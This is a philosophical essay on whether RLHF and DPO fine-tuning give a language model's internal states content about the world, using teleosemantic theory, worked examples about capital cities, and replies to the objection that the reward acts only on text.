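Before training, both ratios are 1, so the implicit rewards are both 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. After training, the gap between the implicit rewards is 0.230, and σ(0.230) is about 0.557, so the loss is −log 0.557 = 0.585. The drop seems small for such a large change in the answers because β is small. With β = 1, the same change in the probabilities would reduce the loss to 0.095.

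Apart from β, the formula contains only the probabilities of strings of text and a label from outside the model that records which string the judge preferred. If we reverse the label and change nothing else, the same change in the probabilities raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.815, and training would push the model towards "Sydney" instead. So Australia's actual capital can affect this stage of training only through the label.

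The label can be enough to make the second premise true. If the judge looks up every answer in an up-to-date official source, the reward depends on where the parliament is, by way of the source and the judge. Had the parliament moved to Sydney the week before, the judge would have preferred "Sydney", and the weights would have changed in the opposite direction. If the judge goes by memory, the reward depends on that memory, which may be out of date. In the paper's example, the judges are stipulated to rank answers by truth. With real preference data, one has to find out how the raters judged the answers.

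Williams reaches a similar conclusion from Shea's theory. He argues that RLHF, unlike pre-training, tends to select against bad answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness", which for factual questions means because they are false. The difference matters most when the most common word pairings in the training text favour a false answer. For example, "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja", but an accurate judge of answers about the two countries' capitals would prefer "Canberra" and "Abuja".

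### How the gradient reaches an internal state

The third premise says that this preference between two strings affects what goes on inside the model. It does so through the *gradient*, which records how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Consider one number h in an internal state, a weight w that helps to produce it, and the score s, which is the log-probability of "Canberra" minus the log-probability of "Sydney". Along this one path, the chain rule of calculus gives

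∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂h × ∂h/∂w

where L is the loss. At the start of the example, the first factor is −0.05, so a higher score means a lower loss. Suppose that increasing h slightly raises the score three times as much, and that increasing w slightly raises h twice as much. The product is −0.05 × 3 × 2 = −0.3. Since this is negative, increasing w reduces the loss, and the training algorithm increases w a little. The next time the model reads a similar prompt, h will be higher. In a real network a weight affects the answer by a huge number of paths, and the algorithm adds them all up.

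The middle factor matters most for the argument. If h has no effect on the score, the middle factor is zero and this path contributes nothing to the change in w, though a researcher might still be able to read the capital off h with a probe. Training responds only to the difference that a state makes to the answer. This helps Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, because the theories of content they rely on also emphasize information that a system uses over information that is merely present.

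However, the algorithm leaves a weight unchanged whenever its gradient is zero, which may be because the weight is already at its best value or because it is irrelevant to the answers in the training data. An internal state can therefore survive fine-tuning even if it doesn't help the model answer correctly. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the states behind true answers survive fine-tuning "because they carry information that matters to success". To show this, one has to find the same state before and after training and also show that training would have counteracted the loss of the information.

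Fine-tuning on many subjects would probably sometimes damage a state the model already has, because many of those subjects share the same weights. For example, an update that makes the model better at writing poems might slightly damage the state that helps it answer questions about capitals. If the training data also contains question-answer pairs about capitals, their gradients push against that damage. The state then persists because of what it does, much as natural selection can preserve an eye by working against mutations that damage it. If the data contains no such pairs, nothing in fine-tuning protects the state, and it survives only by chance.

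*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that current alignment techniques control a model's output and don't significantly alter its internal representations. Its evidence is that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before anyone applied these techniques. This fits a version of the third premise on which fine-tuning mostly preserves states that pre-training produced, and fits less well with the idea that fine-tuning creates new ones. Since the gradient also changes the weights that turn a state into an answer, fine-tuning could improve the answers without changing the state much.

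### Selection without competitors

Frogs with a good reflex left more offspring than frogs with a bad one. But fine-tuning generally works on a single model, so there is no rival copy with a worse state for Australia to be eliminated. The LessWrong forum post *optimisation selective versus predictive* treated gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, as a selective process. A commenter doubted this because all the post's other examples involved "variation and selection".

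Coelho Mollo and Millière call training "a form of selection – through learning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleological theories usually hold that functions come from natural selection or "some other similar process", which leaves open how similar the process has to be. Some philosophers think a part can acquire a function without reproducing, by lasting while its alternatives disappear, as when learning preserves some connections between brain cells while others are lost. This would explain how brain structures can have the function of helping us read, although writing is too recent for evolution to have built them for it. Even in this case, though, the connections that last have competed with others that existed alongside them.

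One reply is that gradient descent changes a model's weights in the same direction as a competition among copies of the model would. Suppose we copy the model many times, make small random changes to each copy's weights, and average the changes, counting each one according to how much it lowered the loss (negatively if it raised it). With enough copies and small enough changes, the average points in the direction that gradient descent would have taken. A strict defender of the selected-effects account can answer that functions depend on what actually happened, and no such competition took place. Someone defending the reply might not know how to refute that answer from the mathematics alone, but could still ask why the account required selection in the first place.

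The reason was the example of the leaking gas hose, which stays in place because its fumes keep repairers away. The leak persists without being compared with any alternative, but each update in gradient descent depends on whether slightly different weights would have done better. Gradient descent is therefore closer to selection than to the hose, even with only one model.

Fine-tuning also has real variants if we count answers instead of models. In RLHF, the chatbot writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In DPO, the data contain both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and training makes one more likely relative to the other. This resembles a rat that tries various things in its cage and ends up pressing the lever. These variants are behaviors, however, while the argument is about internal states. Shea's theory allows for this difference because it requires only that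 feedback stabilize the behavior and that the state help explain the behavior's success. Someone who requires competition among the states themselves will find the third premise much harder to accept.

### From being kept to having a function

On the selected-effects account, the fourth premise is nearly true by definition. If training kept a state because it carried information about capitals, then carrying that information is the state's function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that, on Shea's theory, the functions relevant to representation need not depend solely on biological evolution. The difficulty is in establishing that training kept the state because it carried that information.

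We can't tell from a single pair of answers why a state was useful. A judge who prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" might be rewarding the capital, the smaller city or the longer name. A second pair, in which the judge prefers "Ottawa" to "Toronto", rules out the longer name, and a third, in which the judge prefers "London" to "Manchester", rules out the smaller city. As the pairs accumulate, a state that tracks capitals keeps helping, while a state that tracks city size or name length helps on some pairs and hurts on others. A state's function therefore depends on what the preferred answers have in common across the whole training set, and on which of those common features explains the reward.

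More pairs of this kind will not distinguish "is the capital" from "is the city that the judges believe to be the capital" unless some of the judges' beliefs are false and something corrects them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations toward human beliefs, and that language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. One can accept that fine-tuning gives internal states functions and still think that, because it directs them toward human beliefs, these are the wrong functions to give the states content about the world.

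In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state must have been selected because carrying the information "helped the system's persistence and/or reproduction". This wording suits a frog better than a chatbot. A chatbot that wrongly answers "Sydney" during training doesn't die, and a correct answer doesn't help it live longer or have offspring. A way of answering does persist, along with the weights behind it, and the premise is more plausible if we read it as being about those.

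### Is information plus function enough?

A state can't guide an answer unless later parts of the network respond to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's full account of representation includes this requirement. A representation must carry information, have the function of carrying it, and be used by the system for that reason. The shorter, two-condition version seems to leave use implicit, which is reasonable here because the gradient only favors a state that affects the answer.

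Researchers can also test for use directly. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models answer questions about capitals. When a model answered a question about Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to its internal state. The model produced "Warsaw" with this addition and "Poland" without it. The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and it often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases. So later processing responds to this difference between vectors, at least much of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference is about countries and their capitals or about the words for them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière need the history of training to settle that.

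Their theory also has to be extended slightly. Philosophers developed it mainly for *basic* representations, such as the activity of an edge-detecting cell, whose content doesn't come from anything else that has content. A chatbot's state about uranium gets its information from sentences that are already about uranium. The extended theory therefore classifies it as a non-basic representation with a meaning of its own. The two conditions allow this, since information can pass through a meaningful sentence as well as through a shadow on a retina. Still, a theory that works for frogs and edge-detecting cells may not be complete for states that come from reading.

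Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, worries that the theory attributes content to too many systems. Engineers tune simple feedback controllers, such as a car's cruise control, so that their internal states guide successful behavior. Kryszak asks what makes a language model different, given that people judge success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that there is no difference in kind. If a controller's internal state carries information about the car's speed and engineers kept it for that reason, it may well have a very simple content, which is wrong when the speedometer breaks. This will seem absurd to anyone who thinks that content requires a mind, but it is much less absurd if a single cell in the visual cortex can have content too.

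What a state is about might also be hard to put into words. The authors suggest that a model trained so differently from us could have partly or wholly "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. A state that helps with questions about capitals might stand for something like "the city to name when someone asks where a country is run from", and so cover The Hague, where the Dutch government sits, as well as Amsterdam, the Dutch capital. That state would still be about cities, and the five premises allow for it because they only require that a state carry information about something outside language and have the function of carrying it.

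### How a chatbot can be wrong and still have content

On the teleosemantic view, a state can be wrong only if it is supposed to match something, so the fact that chatbots make things up does not show that their internal states can't be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion that activates edge-detecting cells where there is no edge.

Suppose fine-tuning has favored a set of states because they track which city is a country's capital. Asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, the chatbot enters the state associated with Almaty, which stopped being the capital in 1997, and answers "Almaty". The state has failed at its function of tracking the capital, so it misrepresents Kazakhstan. If its function were only to track which words go together, it might have performed that function perfectly, since a great deal of older text calls Almaty (or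 Alma-Ata) the capital. The answer would still be false, but the internal state would not misrepresent anything about Kazakhstan.

According to the paper, representations have to be accurate enough, enough of the time, to be useful. A rabbit's danger signal can be useful despite many false alarms because it sometimes detects a real predator, but wrong answers about capitals have no comparable benefit. If a state had been no better than chance during training, it could not have been rewarded for tracking capitals, so it would have no function of tracking them and could not fail at it. A state that did acquire this function can still become unreliable later. If a dozen countries moved their capitals next year, a chatbot with fixed weights would get a dozen more answers wrong, but its states would still be about capitals.

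A false answer also need not involve a state that misrepresents its subject. When a chatbot invents a court case with a plausible name and date, it may have no internal state that training kept for carrying information about that case, because the case doesn't exist. The states that make a citation look right may have worked exactly as they did when training rewarded them.

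## The objection that reward acts only on text

Critics argue that fine-tuning can only teach a model what text people approve of. A rater reads two answers, say, about Canberra, and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make some strings of text more probable and others less. The rater may have lived in Canberra and walked past the parliament every day, but the model receives only her preference between the two answers.

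Cojocariu makes this objection. He accepts much of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, including that text carries traces of the world, that training is a real kind of selection, and that raters apply norms such as factual accuracy. But he disputes what the training selects for. A frog's cell responds to flies, and flies also determine whether the frog eats, whereas a language model produces text that someone else judges. He writes that RLHF introduces "extra-linguistic norms on text" but no "extra-linguistic contact with the world".

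Cojocariu combines three claims: selection acts on text, the model only borrows the rater's connection to the world, and the model has no stake in being right, whereas a frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry. In animals, he says, selection comes from the world, the animal's own dealings with the world set the standard, and survival is at stake. He thinks these features occur together so reliably that nobody noticed teleosemantics depended on them until language models separated them.

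Frogs, bees and bacteria have all three features, but that doesn't show that content requires all three. They are also all made of cells, and nobody makes that a requirement for content. A theory that requires the three features needs a separate argument for each one.

Cojocariu also holds a more radical view. He thinks a cat tracking a mouse is connected to the mouse without representing it, and that a child builds up the same sort of connection by meeting cats before she learns the word. Words can then attach to that connection. On this view, no reward could connect a text-only model to the world, and adding a camera wouldn't help. Someone who believes this doesn't need an objection about reward, because they already reject the teleosemantic account of content. The objection is more interesting as a challenge to people who accept that account for frogs.

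### What task is the model performing?

Text-bound models handle only text, and Williams raises the difficulty that they seem to have only one task, turning text into more text. His definition of text-bound models does make an exception for "human feedback signals".

He replies that we can describe the same performance in two ways. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and hardly anyone hears about it for a short while. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" now fails if its task is to answer factual questions, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

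Williams chooses between the descriptions by looking at why the model came to answer this way. Fine-tuning for accuracy, unlike pre-training, penalizes an answer because it is false, so its falsity helps cause the model to give that answer less often. The truth of the remaining answers is therefore "not merely a fortunate side effect" of training.

Cojocariu would say that the rater is still judging a piece of text. That is true, but the rater is judging whether the text is accurate, which doesn't depend on the text alone. If Poland moved its capital, the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would stay the same, but a rater who had heard the news would reject it. Cojocariu says that training selects for "linguistic adequacy". If an adequate answer has to be true, then which answers are adequate depends partly on facts about the world, such as which city is Poland's capital.

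Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also concludes that language models don't represent the world directly. He thinks they represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers construct. The same reply applies, since if the makers count only true answers as appropriate, which texts belong to the class depends on the facts. Ruyant is also asking what a whole language model represents, in the sense that a scientific model represents something, which is a different question from what its internal states represent. A model could represent a class of texts in that sense and still have internal states about cities.

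*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that language models interact with the world only through earlier language use, but sees some initial promise in the idea that training gives them functions concerning the world. So the objection can't rest only on the medium being text, and a critic also needs to explain why a cause that works through a rater's label shouldn't count.

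### Between the fact and the update

One explanation is that once the rater has clicked, the truth has nothing left to do. Take two copies of a model with the same weights, and give them the same prompt, the same pair of answers and the same label. In one case the rater was right, and in the other she was mistaken. Both copies change in exactly the same way. If T is whether the preferred answer is true, R is the label and U is the update, then for a given prompt, pair of answers and set of starting weights

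P(U | R, T) = P(U | R)

Once the label is fixed, the truth makes no further difference to the update. Philosophers say that the label *screens off* the truth from the update. This can seem to imply that only the label trains the model.

That doesn't follow, because the truth of the answers can make a big difference to what the model learns even though it acts only through the label in each case. If a rater sees 1,000 pairs, each with one true answer and one false one, and picks the true one 90 percent of the time, she pushes the model towards the truth 900 times and away from it 100 times. If she tossed a coin instead, it would be about 500 times each way. Every causal chain works like this. When you flip a switch, you turn on the light, even though the current through the bulb would be the same if a falling book had flipped it.

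Animals also learn through signals that stand between them and the world. When a rat eats something nourishing, cells in its midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into a region called the nucleus accumbens, which helps the rat learn to seek out the food again. In experiments described in *Intravascular Food Reward*, researchers paired a calorie-free flavor with glucose delivered directly into rats' small intestines. Rats can learn to associate the two, but drugs that blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens interfered with this learning. So glucose affects what a rat learns at least partly through dopamine. To the extent that it does, the same burst of dopamine in the same circumstances would change the rat's brain in the same way with or without glucose.

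The same holds for Cojocariu's own examples. He says that a child learns the word "hot" from being burned. But the burn teaches her through nerve signals, and the hot stove itself doesn't enter her brain, just as Canberra doesn't enter a chatbot. The same holds even for the frog. Given how many offspring each frog leaves and which genes they inherit, whether the parents ate flies or seeds makes no further difference to the next generation's genes.

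If a nearer cause always took the place of a more distant one, the rat would learn only about dopamine, the child only about pain, and the frog's reflex would be only about numbers of offspring. This defence of the objection proves too much, because it would also rule out teleosemantics for animals. Neither Cojocariu nor Williams draws the comparison with dopamine, and it shows only that an intermediate signal doesn't by itself rule out content about the world. Animals' signals might still be better connected to the world than a rater's clicks.

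### Sugar and sweetener

A critic can say that they are, because an animal's later success corrects its signals. Experiments with sweeteners show how this works.

Sucralose tastes sweet but has no calories. According to *Palatable Hyper-Caloric Foods Impact on Neuronal Plasticity*, drinking it raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens about as much as drinking ordinary sugar (sucrose) does. If the dopamine signal is supposed to pick out nourishing food, this response is an error, like a rater's click on "Sydney". But the error doesn't last, because sweetness alone doesn't produce the full reward of a good meal. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review, reports that animals prefer both sucrose and the calorie-free sweetener saccharin to water, but prefer sucrose by a much wider margin, even when the two are equally sweet. They are also more willing to press a lever for sucrose.

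Researchers have separated taste from nutrition more completely by using mice that lack a gene needed for tasting sweetness. When offered two bottles, these mice came to prefer the side where they had been drinking sucrose, but sucralose had no such effect. Drinking sucrose also raised their dopamine. They learned more slowly than mice that can taste sugar, presumably because they had to rely on what happened after they swallowed. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes earlier work in which animals came to strongly prefer a drink with no nutrients after experimenters paired it with glucose delivered to the gut or the blood.

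A mouse has an early signal that depends on taste and a later one that depends on nutrition, and the later signal can correct the early one. Evolution also corrects these signals, though much more slowly, because animals whose signals kept leading them to useless food would have left fewer offspring.

A chatbot gets no comparable correction from the world. If a rater wrongly prefers "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training adjusts the weights toward that answer. The chatbot doesn't then act on the answer, discover that it is wrong and revise its weights. Its next rating may well come from someone who makes the same mistake, and its weights stay fixed after release.

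This is the critic's best answer, because correction affects what a state is about. If a mouse learned from taste alone, it would acquire a state that helped it find sweet things, and we would have little reason to say the state was about nourishing food. The after-effects of eating distinguish nourishing food from food that is merely sweet. A chatbot's training must likewise distinguish true answers from answers that raters merely believe or like, and whether it does depends on how the raters judge.

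Even so, the answer doesn't support the claim about the medium, because correction requires the model to handle only text. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver want AI systems to learn from measurable results, such as a person's resting heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. They still see a role for human feedback if it is based on the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tastes.

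Suppose a text-only model writes cake recipes. One group of raters reads the recipes and picks the ones that sound good. Another group bakes and eats the cakes before choosing. Either way, the model only gets a number, which only changes the probability of text, so Cojocariu's objection applies equally to both. But if a recipe calls for a bit too much baking soda, the bakers will taste it, while the readers may not notice. An internal state that tracks how much baking soda a cake needs is therefore much more plausibly about baking soda if it comes from training on the bakers' ratings.

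Most preference data for factual questions probably comes from raters who judge answers mostly by reading them, not by testing them against the world. Still, correction comes in degrees. A rater who looks things up is correcting her first impression. Developers who collect new preference data may also fix a mistake that users have complained about, though this is slow and depends on somebody noticing the mistake. It also depends on people other than the model, which brings back the claim that the model's connection to the world is borrowed.

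### A connection on loan

Cojocariu writes that in training "the LLM's selection history borrows its world-connection from the raters". When frogs evolve a reflex, the animals whose states acquire content are the ones that live or die by the results. In a language model's training, by contrast, the raters know about the world, not the model being trained. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes any grounding these models have as "human-delivered", and says that they can only subtract from it, by making things up.

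This is right as history, and the example of a dog learning to find cocaine helps show whether that history matters. The trainer hides some cocaine in one of several boxes and gives the dog a toy when it sits down by the correct one. The dog doesn't know which box earns the toy until it gets one, so every reward depends on the trainer's knowledge. If she mixes up the boxes, she rewards the dog for the wrong thing. The standard of success is borrowed, in Cojocariu's terms. But it is natural to say that the dog ends up with a state about cocaine, or at least about its smell, and that this state is wrong when the dog sits down by an empty box. The state will still have the function that training gave it even if the trainer retires or forgets what she knew about the boxes.

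So a standard that someone else supplies can give an animal a state with content. The dog is also a counterexample to Cojocariu's claim that language models are the first systems to have some but not all of his three features.

He could reply that the dog smells the cocaine, while a text-only model has nothing that corresponds to smelling Canberra. This difference is real and important, but it concerns what goes into the model, not how training rewards what comes out. Information about Canberra reaches the model through a chain of testimony, as information about uranium reaches most people. Anyone who finds that inadequate would need to argue against testimony itself, because replacing the raters with something better wouldn't help.

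*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so there is "no principled guarantee" that a model stands in a representational relation to the world. The paper is right that there is no such guarantee. The dog's trainer could have rewarded the dog for finding coffee instead, and the dog would then have had a state about coffee. But on a selected-effects account, a state's function depends on what training actually rewarded, so the state has that function even though training could have been different. Because training could have been different, we know very little about what a model's states are about if we know only that a company used RLHF, and we need to know what the raters did.

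### Nothing to lose

Cojocariu thinks the purposes in teleosemantics have to come from an organism's bodily situation, "where getting things wrong risks death". A chatbot isn't in danger when it gives the wrong capital for a country.

Sitting by the wrong box doesn't put the dog in danger either. The dog has a stake in getting the toy, but none in cocaine. Shea's theory doesn't require the learner to benefit either. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever for brain stimulation that does it no good. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the evolutionary account of functions to language models: a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss during training. This account doesn't require the model to have a stake, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's states are about the world, since the pre-training loss concerns only tokens.

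Philosophers also use the case of Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact replica of a man formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so a theory that derives all content from evolution implies that he has no thoughts about anything. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains, Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content, but thinks he could acquire some by interacting with his surroundings, getting feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure. This helps to show that learning can give internal states content without evolution. It doesn't show that they can have content without a stake, because Swampman has a body and can starve.

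One could insist that functions exist only where a living thing is keeping itself alive. Then a chatbot's internal states would have no functions, but neither would what the rat acquired when it learned to press the lever or what the dog acquired from its training. That seems hard to accept without some independent reason for the restriction, and Cojocariu's main reason is that the standard examples all involve survival.

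One way having a stake helps animals is that the consequences of their mistakes can correct them. A mouse that misjudges a food, for example, is still hungry afterwards. But the correction, rather than the stake, helps determine what the mouse's state is about, and either can occur without the other. An animal killed by its first mistake had a stake but learns nothing from the mistake. A model that writes cake recipes can learn from the people who ate the cakes, even though it has nothing at stake itself.

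### A map of Earth on Mars

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Gravity there is 38 percent of Earth's, so "heavy" and "light" begin to change meaning. "Outside" no longer means open air, because going outside without a suit would kill you. Dust storms replace rain. The settlers' language changes because they have to cope with living on Mars. The model may keep suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

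He contrasts this with the frog, whose cell stops firing if you take away the fly. He calls this dependence causal coupling and says that the model has only causal ancestry, meaning that encounters with air and rain are among the remote causes of its weights, but its states vary with text and not with the weather.

Cojocariu is right that the world can change around a model without changing the model, although the details of the example are easy to dispute. People have written a great deal about Mars, and a current chatbot would very likely warn the settlers not to open the airlock, but only if somebody told it where it was.

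It doesn't follow that the model's states are about text. Suppose you leave your car on the third floor of a parking garage and someone tows it. Your memory of where the car is doesn't change, so it is now wrong. Many of our beliefs are also about things that have no present effect on us, and they go out of date. The frog's cell is a detector, but a state can have content without working like one.

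Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but that map is still about Earth. He is also right that a map drawn from other maps preserves the geography without anyone visiting the terrain, but such a map can still put a river in the wrong place. A map needs people to interpret it, which a model's internal state is not supposed to need, so the comparison can't prove that the state has content. It does show that something can have content about a place even if it is far from that place or copied from something else.

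In the Mars case, as in the move to Kraków, the world has changed but the text doesn't yet reflect it, and the model's training determines whether its old answer involves a mistake about the world. If training rewarded the model for tracking which city is Poland's capital, the move to Kraków makes its state false. But training never rewarded it for tracking the air outside a Martian settlement, so when it recommends fresh air, its state may be an accurate one about Earth that the settlers are using in the wrong place.

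On Mars, the model lacks information about its surroundings. If a settler asks whether there is a dust storm outside right now, no state inside the model correlates with the answer. The first condition for content therefore fails, and fine-tuning for accuracy can't strengthen a correlation that doesn't exist. The model needs a tighter link to the world, but not necessarily a body or a camera. A weather station that added the wind speed to the prompt every few minutes would supply the missing information, and the model would still process only text.

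## What the reward selects for: truth, rater belief or approval

If a rater's choice of answer can connect a chatbot's internal states to Canberra, her reason for choosing it matters. She picks the answer she likes better, usually because she believes it, and her beliefs about capital cities are mostly true. So training on her choices might favor internal states that track the truth, states that track what people like her believe, or states that track whatever wins their approval. On an ordinary question about capitals, all three lead to the same answer.

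*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that fine-tuning shifts a model's states toward representing human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. Before fine-tuning, according to the paper, those states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear near which. The paper adds that a model might still understand things, because understanding doesn't require states directed at the world.

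Selection for rater belief is still partly compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because beliefs are not text. A state about which city people believe to be Australia's capital is about people, and arguably about the city too, so even a model that handles only text would have a state about something outside language. But the state would have the wrong condition for being correct, since it would stay correct if the parliament moved to Sydney and nobody noticed.

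### A thousand comparisons

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers about capital cities, each with one true answer and one false one, and pick the true answer 950 times. Whether training favors truth, rather than what raters believe or approve of, depends on the 50 pairs where they picked the false answer.

The errors might follow a pattern. Suppose the raters are well informed, except that they all think the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, that of Nigeria is Lagos, and so on for a few more countries. If 50 of the 1,000 pairs are about those countries, a state that tracks what the raters believe can lead the model to the preferred answer every time, while a state that tracks the actual capitals does so only 950 times.

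Or the errors might be random. Say the raters know every capital but hit the wrong button in 5 percent of pairs, and nothing about the question or the answers predicts when. The true answer then has a 95 percent chance of winning each pair. A model can't do better than back the true answer every time, because backing a false one trades a 95 percent chance for a 5 percent chance. (A large model that saw the same pairs many times could memorize the 50 slips, but this wouldn't help it with new pairs.)

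| What the state tracks | Matches if errors follow a pattern | Expected matches if errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| The actual capital | 950 | 950 |
| What the raters believe | 1,000 | 950 |

Reward models and DPO both learn from the gap between the rewards of the two answers in a pair. Suppose raters choose the wrong answer in 5 percent of pairs, and a truth-tracking state produces the same gap on every pair. The average loss is then lowest, at about 0.199, when the gap is log 19, or about 2.94, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence in the true answer. If the raters' errors are random, no general rule can achieve a lower average loss, and the average gradient at that gap is zero. If the errors follow a pattern, a state that tracks the raters' beliefs can bring the loss close to zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the model toward the raters' mistakes.

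Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree. This catches people who click at random, but it doesn't catch the mistake about Almaty, since everyone made it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a related point: any bias from raters' shared working conditions may be correlated across raters, and agreement checks will leave it in the data. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they made the same mistake.

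When the raters' errors follow a pattern, Shea's rough test favors the view that the model's state represents what the raters believe. The model would earn less reward on the 50 pairs if its state tracked the actual capitals a little better, and more if it tracked the raters' beliefs a little better. That view seems right for Kazakhstan and Nigeria but is less clear for the other countries, because the model might have a state that tracks capitals, plus a few learned exceptions. Williams describes a mechanism of this kind in a pre-trained model, which could start from the actual relations between countries and capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth, for example to imitate someone who is bad at geography. A fine-tuned model could match the raters 1,000 times in the same way, with one state about capitals and another about what raters get wrong.

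These two designs give the same answers, so they earn the same reward. Williams proposes an experiment that might tell them apart. Researchers would adjust a model's internal states to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, then separately adjust them to match the statistics of the words more closely, and see which change improves performance more. The same method could be used to compare truth with rater belief, but only if the two differ on enough questions.

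### Why random errors don't settle it

Random errors don't put a state that tracks the truth at a disadvantage, but this doesn't show that training selected for truth. The raters in that example know every capital, so a state that tracks the actual capital and a state that tracks what the raters believe would lead to the same answer on every pair. They may even be the same state, a single vector that correlates with both the fact and the belief. We therefore have to ask which correlation explains the reward.

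The label depends more directly on the rater's belief than on where the parliament is. The labels would stay the same if the parliament moved to Sydney without the raters hearing of it, and they would change if someone convinced the raters that it had moved when it hadn't. The frog's case is different, because its cell is about flies rather than shadows on its retina, and this is because only the flies fed its ancestors. In the chatbot's training, the rater's belief plays the role that flies played for those ancestors.

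On the other hand, the raters believe Australia's capital is Canberra because they learned it from different teachers, atlases and news reports, most of which would have named another city if the capital had been elsewhere. Learning also can't always be about its nearest cause, or a rat would learn only about dopamine.

A dog trained to find cocaine has a state about cocaine rather than about the trainer's opinion, provided that the trainer gives nothing away, because the dog can smell the cocaine but has no access to the opinion. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer only when he could see someone who knew the answer and who tensed or relaxed slightly as the taps reached the right number. Both animals earned rewards that depended on somebody's beliefs, but they learned to track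 different things because they had different information.

A model limited to text is in some ways more like Hans than like the dog. Text carries information about capitals only through what its writers believed, so the model's states will usually correlate better with common belief than with the facts. That doesn't make the states about belief, since what a state correlates with best doesn't settle what it is about. But unlike the dog, the model has no independent source of evidence for the truth when people are wrong.

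I would give most weight to whether anything corrects the raters' beliefs. Those beliefs explain each label, but not why the labels would change within days of a government's moving to another city, or why raters who have never met agree. Which city is actually the capital explains both, at least where people who get it wrong soon find out. For the death toll of an obscure medieval battle, raters may all have read the same mistaken book, and nothing will ever correct them. In that case the truth doesn't explain the labels, and a state that training favored is at best about the accepted figure. Even for capitals, though, a defender of the belief reading can say that the truth explains only the beliefs, and that the beliefs explain everything about the reward. The 1,000 comparisons can't refute this.

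What counts as one of the 50 errors also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several roles. Raters may extend the designers' beliefs to cases the designers have no time to judge, so the designers can always overrule them. Or they may provide evidence, either about the facts or about what a community believes. If developers want to know what people in some community think the capital of Kazakhstan is, a rater has done her job if she picks "Almaty" because everyone around her would.

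### If Poland's capital moved to Kraków

Williams imagines that Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków unnoticed. A model that still answers "Warsaw" then fails to identify the capital but correctly predicts what people write. Matching what raters believe would be a third task, and the model would start to fail at each of the three at a different time.

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw on Monday and most people hear about it on Friday. Because of older text, "Warsaw" remains the more common way to finish "The capital of Poland is" for another ten years. The model's state becomes inaccurate on Monday if its function is to track Poland's capital, on Friday if its function is to track what people believe, and after ten years if its function is to track which words go together. The model answers "Warsaw" throughout, so we can't tell from its behavior which function the state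 has.

Suppose that the developers run another round of preference tuning on Wednesday. Most raters prefer "Warsaw", so training makes the model less likely to answer "Kraków", which is true. On Saturday, the same raters prefer "Kraków". The labels match the raters' beliefs on both days but match the truth only on Saturday. However, the raters would not have changed their minds by Saturday without the move on Monday.

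So Williams is right that RLHF can penalize an answer because it is false, but only when a rater knows, or at least suspects, that it is false. On Wednesday, raters don't yet suspect that "Warsaw" is false, so its falsity doesn't affect their ratings. A delay of a few days affects very few ratings, so this hardly matters for capitals. It would matter a good deal for a medical treatment that most people go on recommending for decades after researchers have found that it doesn't work.

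### Helpfulness

Most raters aren't judging only whether answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this, and claim that preference tuning gives states the function of tracking facts only insofar as accuracy is an explicit criterion. A footnote adds that this may hold only in the domains where accuracy was emphasized. But they also think helpfulness is "arguably world-involving", because a helpful answer helps users achieve their goals, and whether it does depends on how things turn out, not on whether the answer is coherent. If you ask how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, a helpful answer gets the wax out. They say something similar about harmlessness, which depends on what would happen if people acted on an answer. Even following instructions might involve the world, since whether many instructions succeed depends on what happens there.

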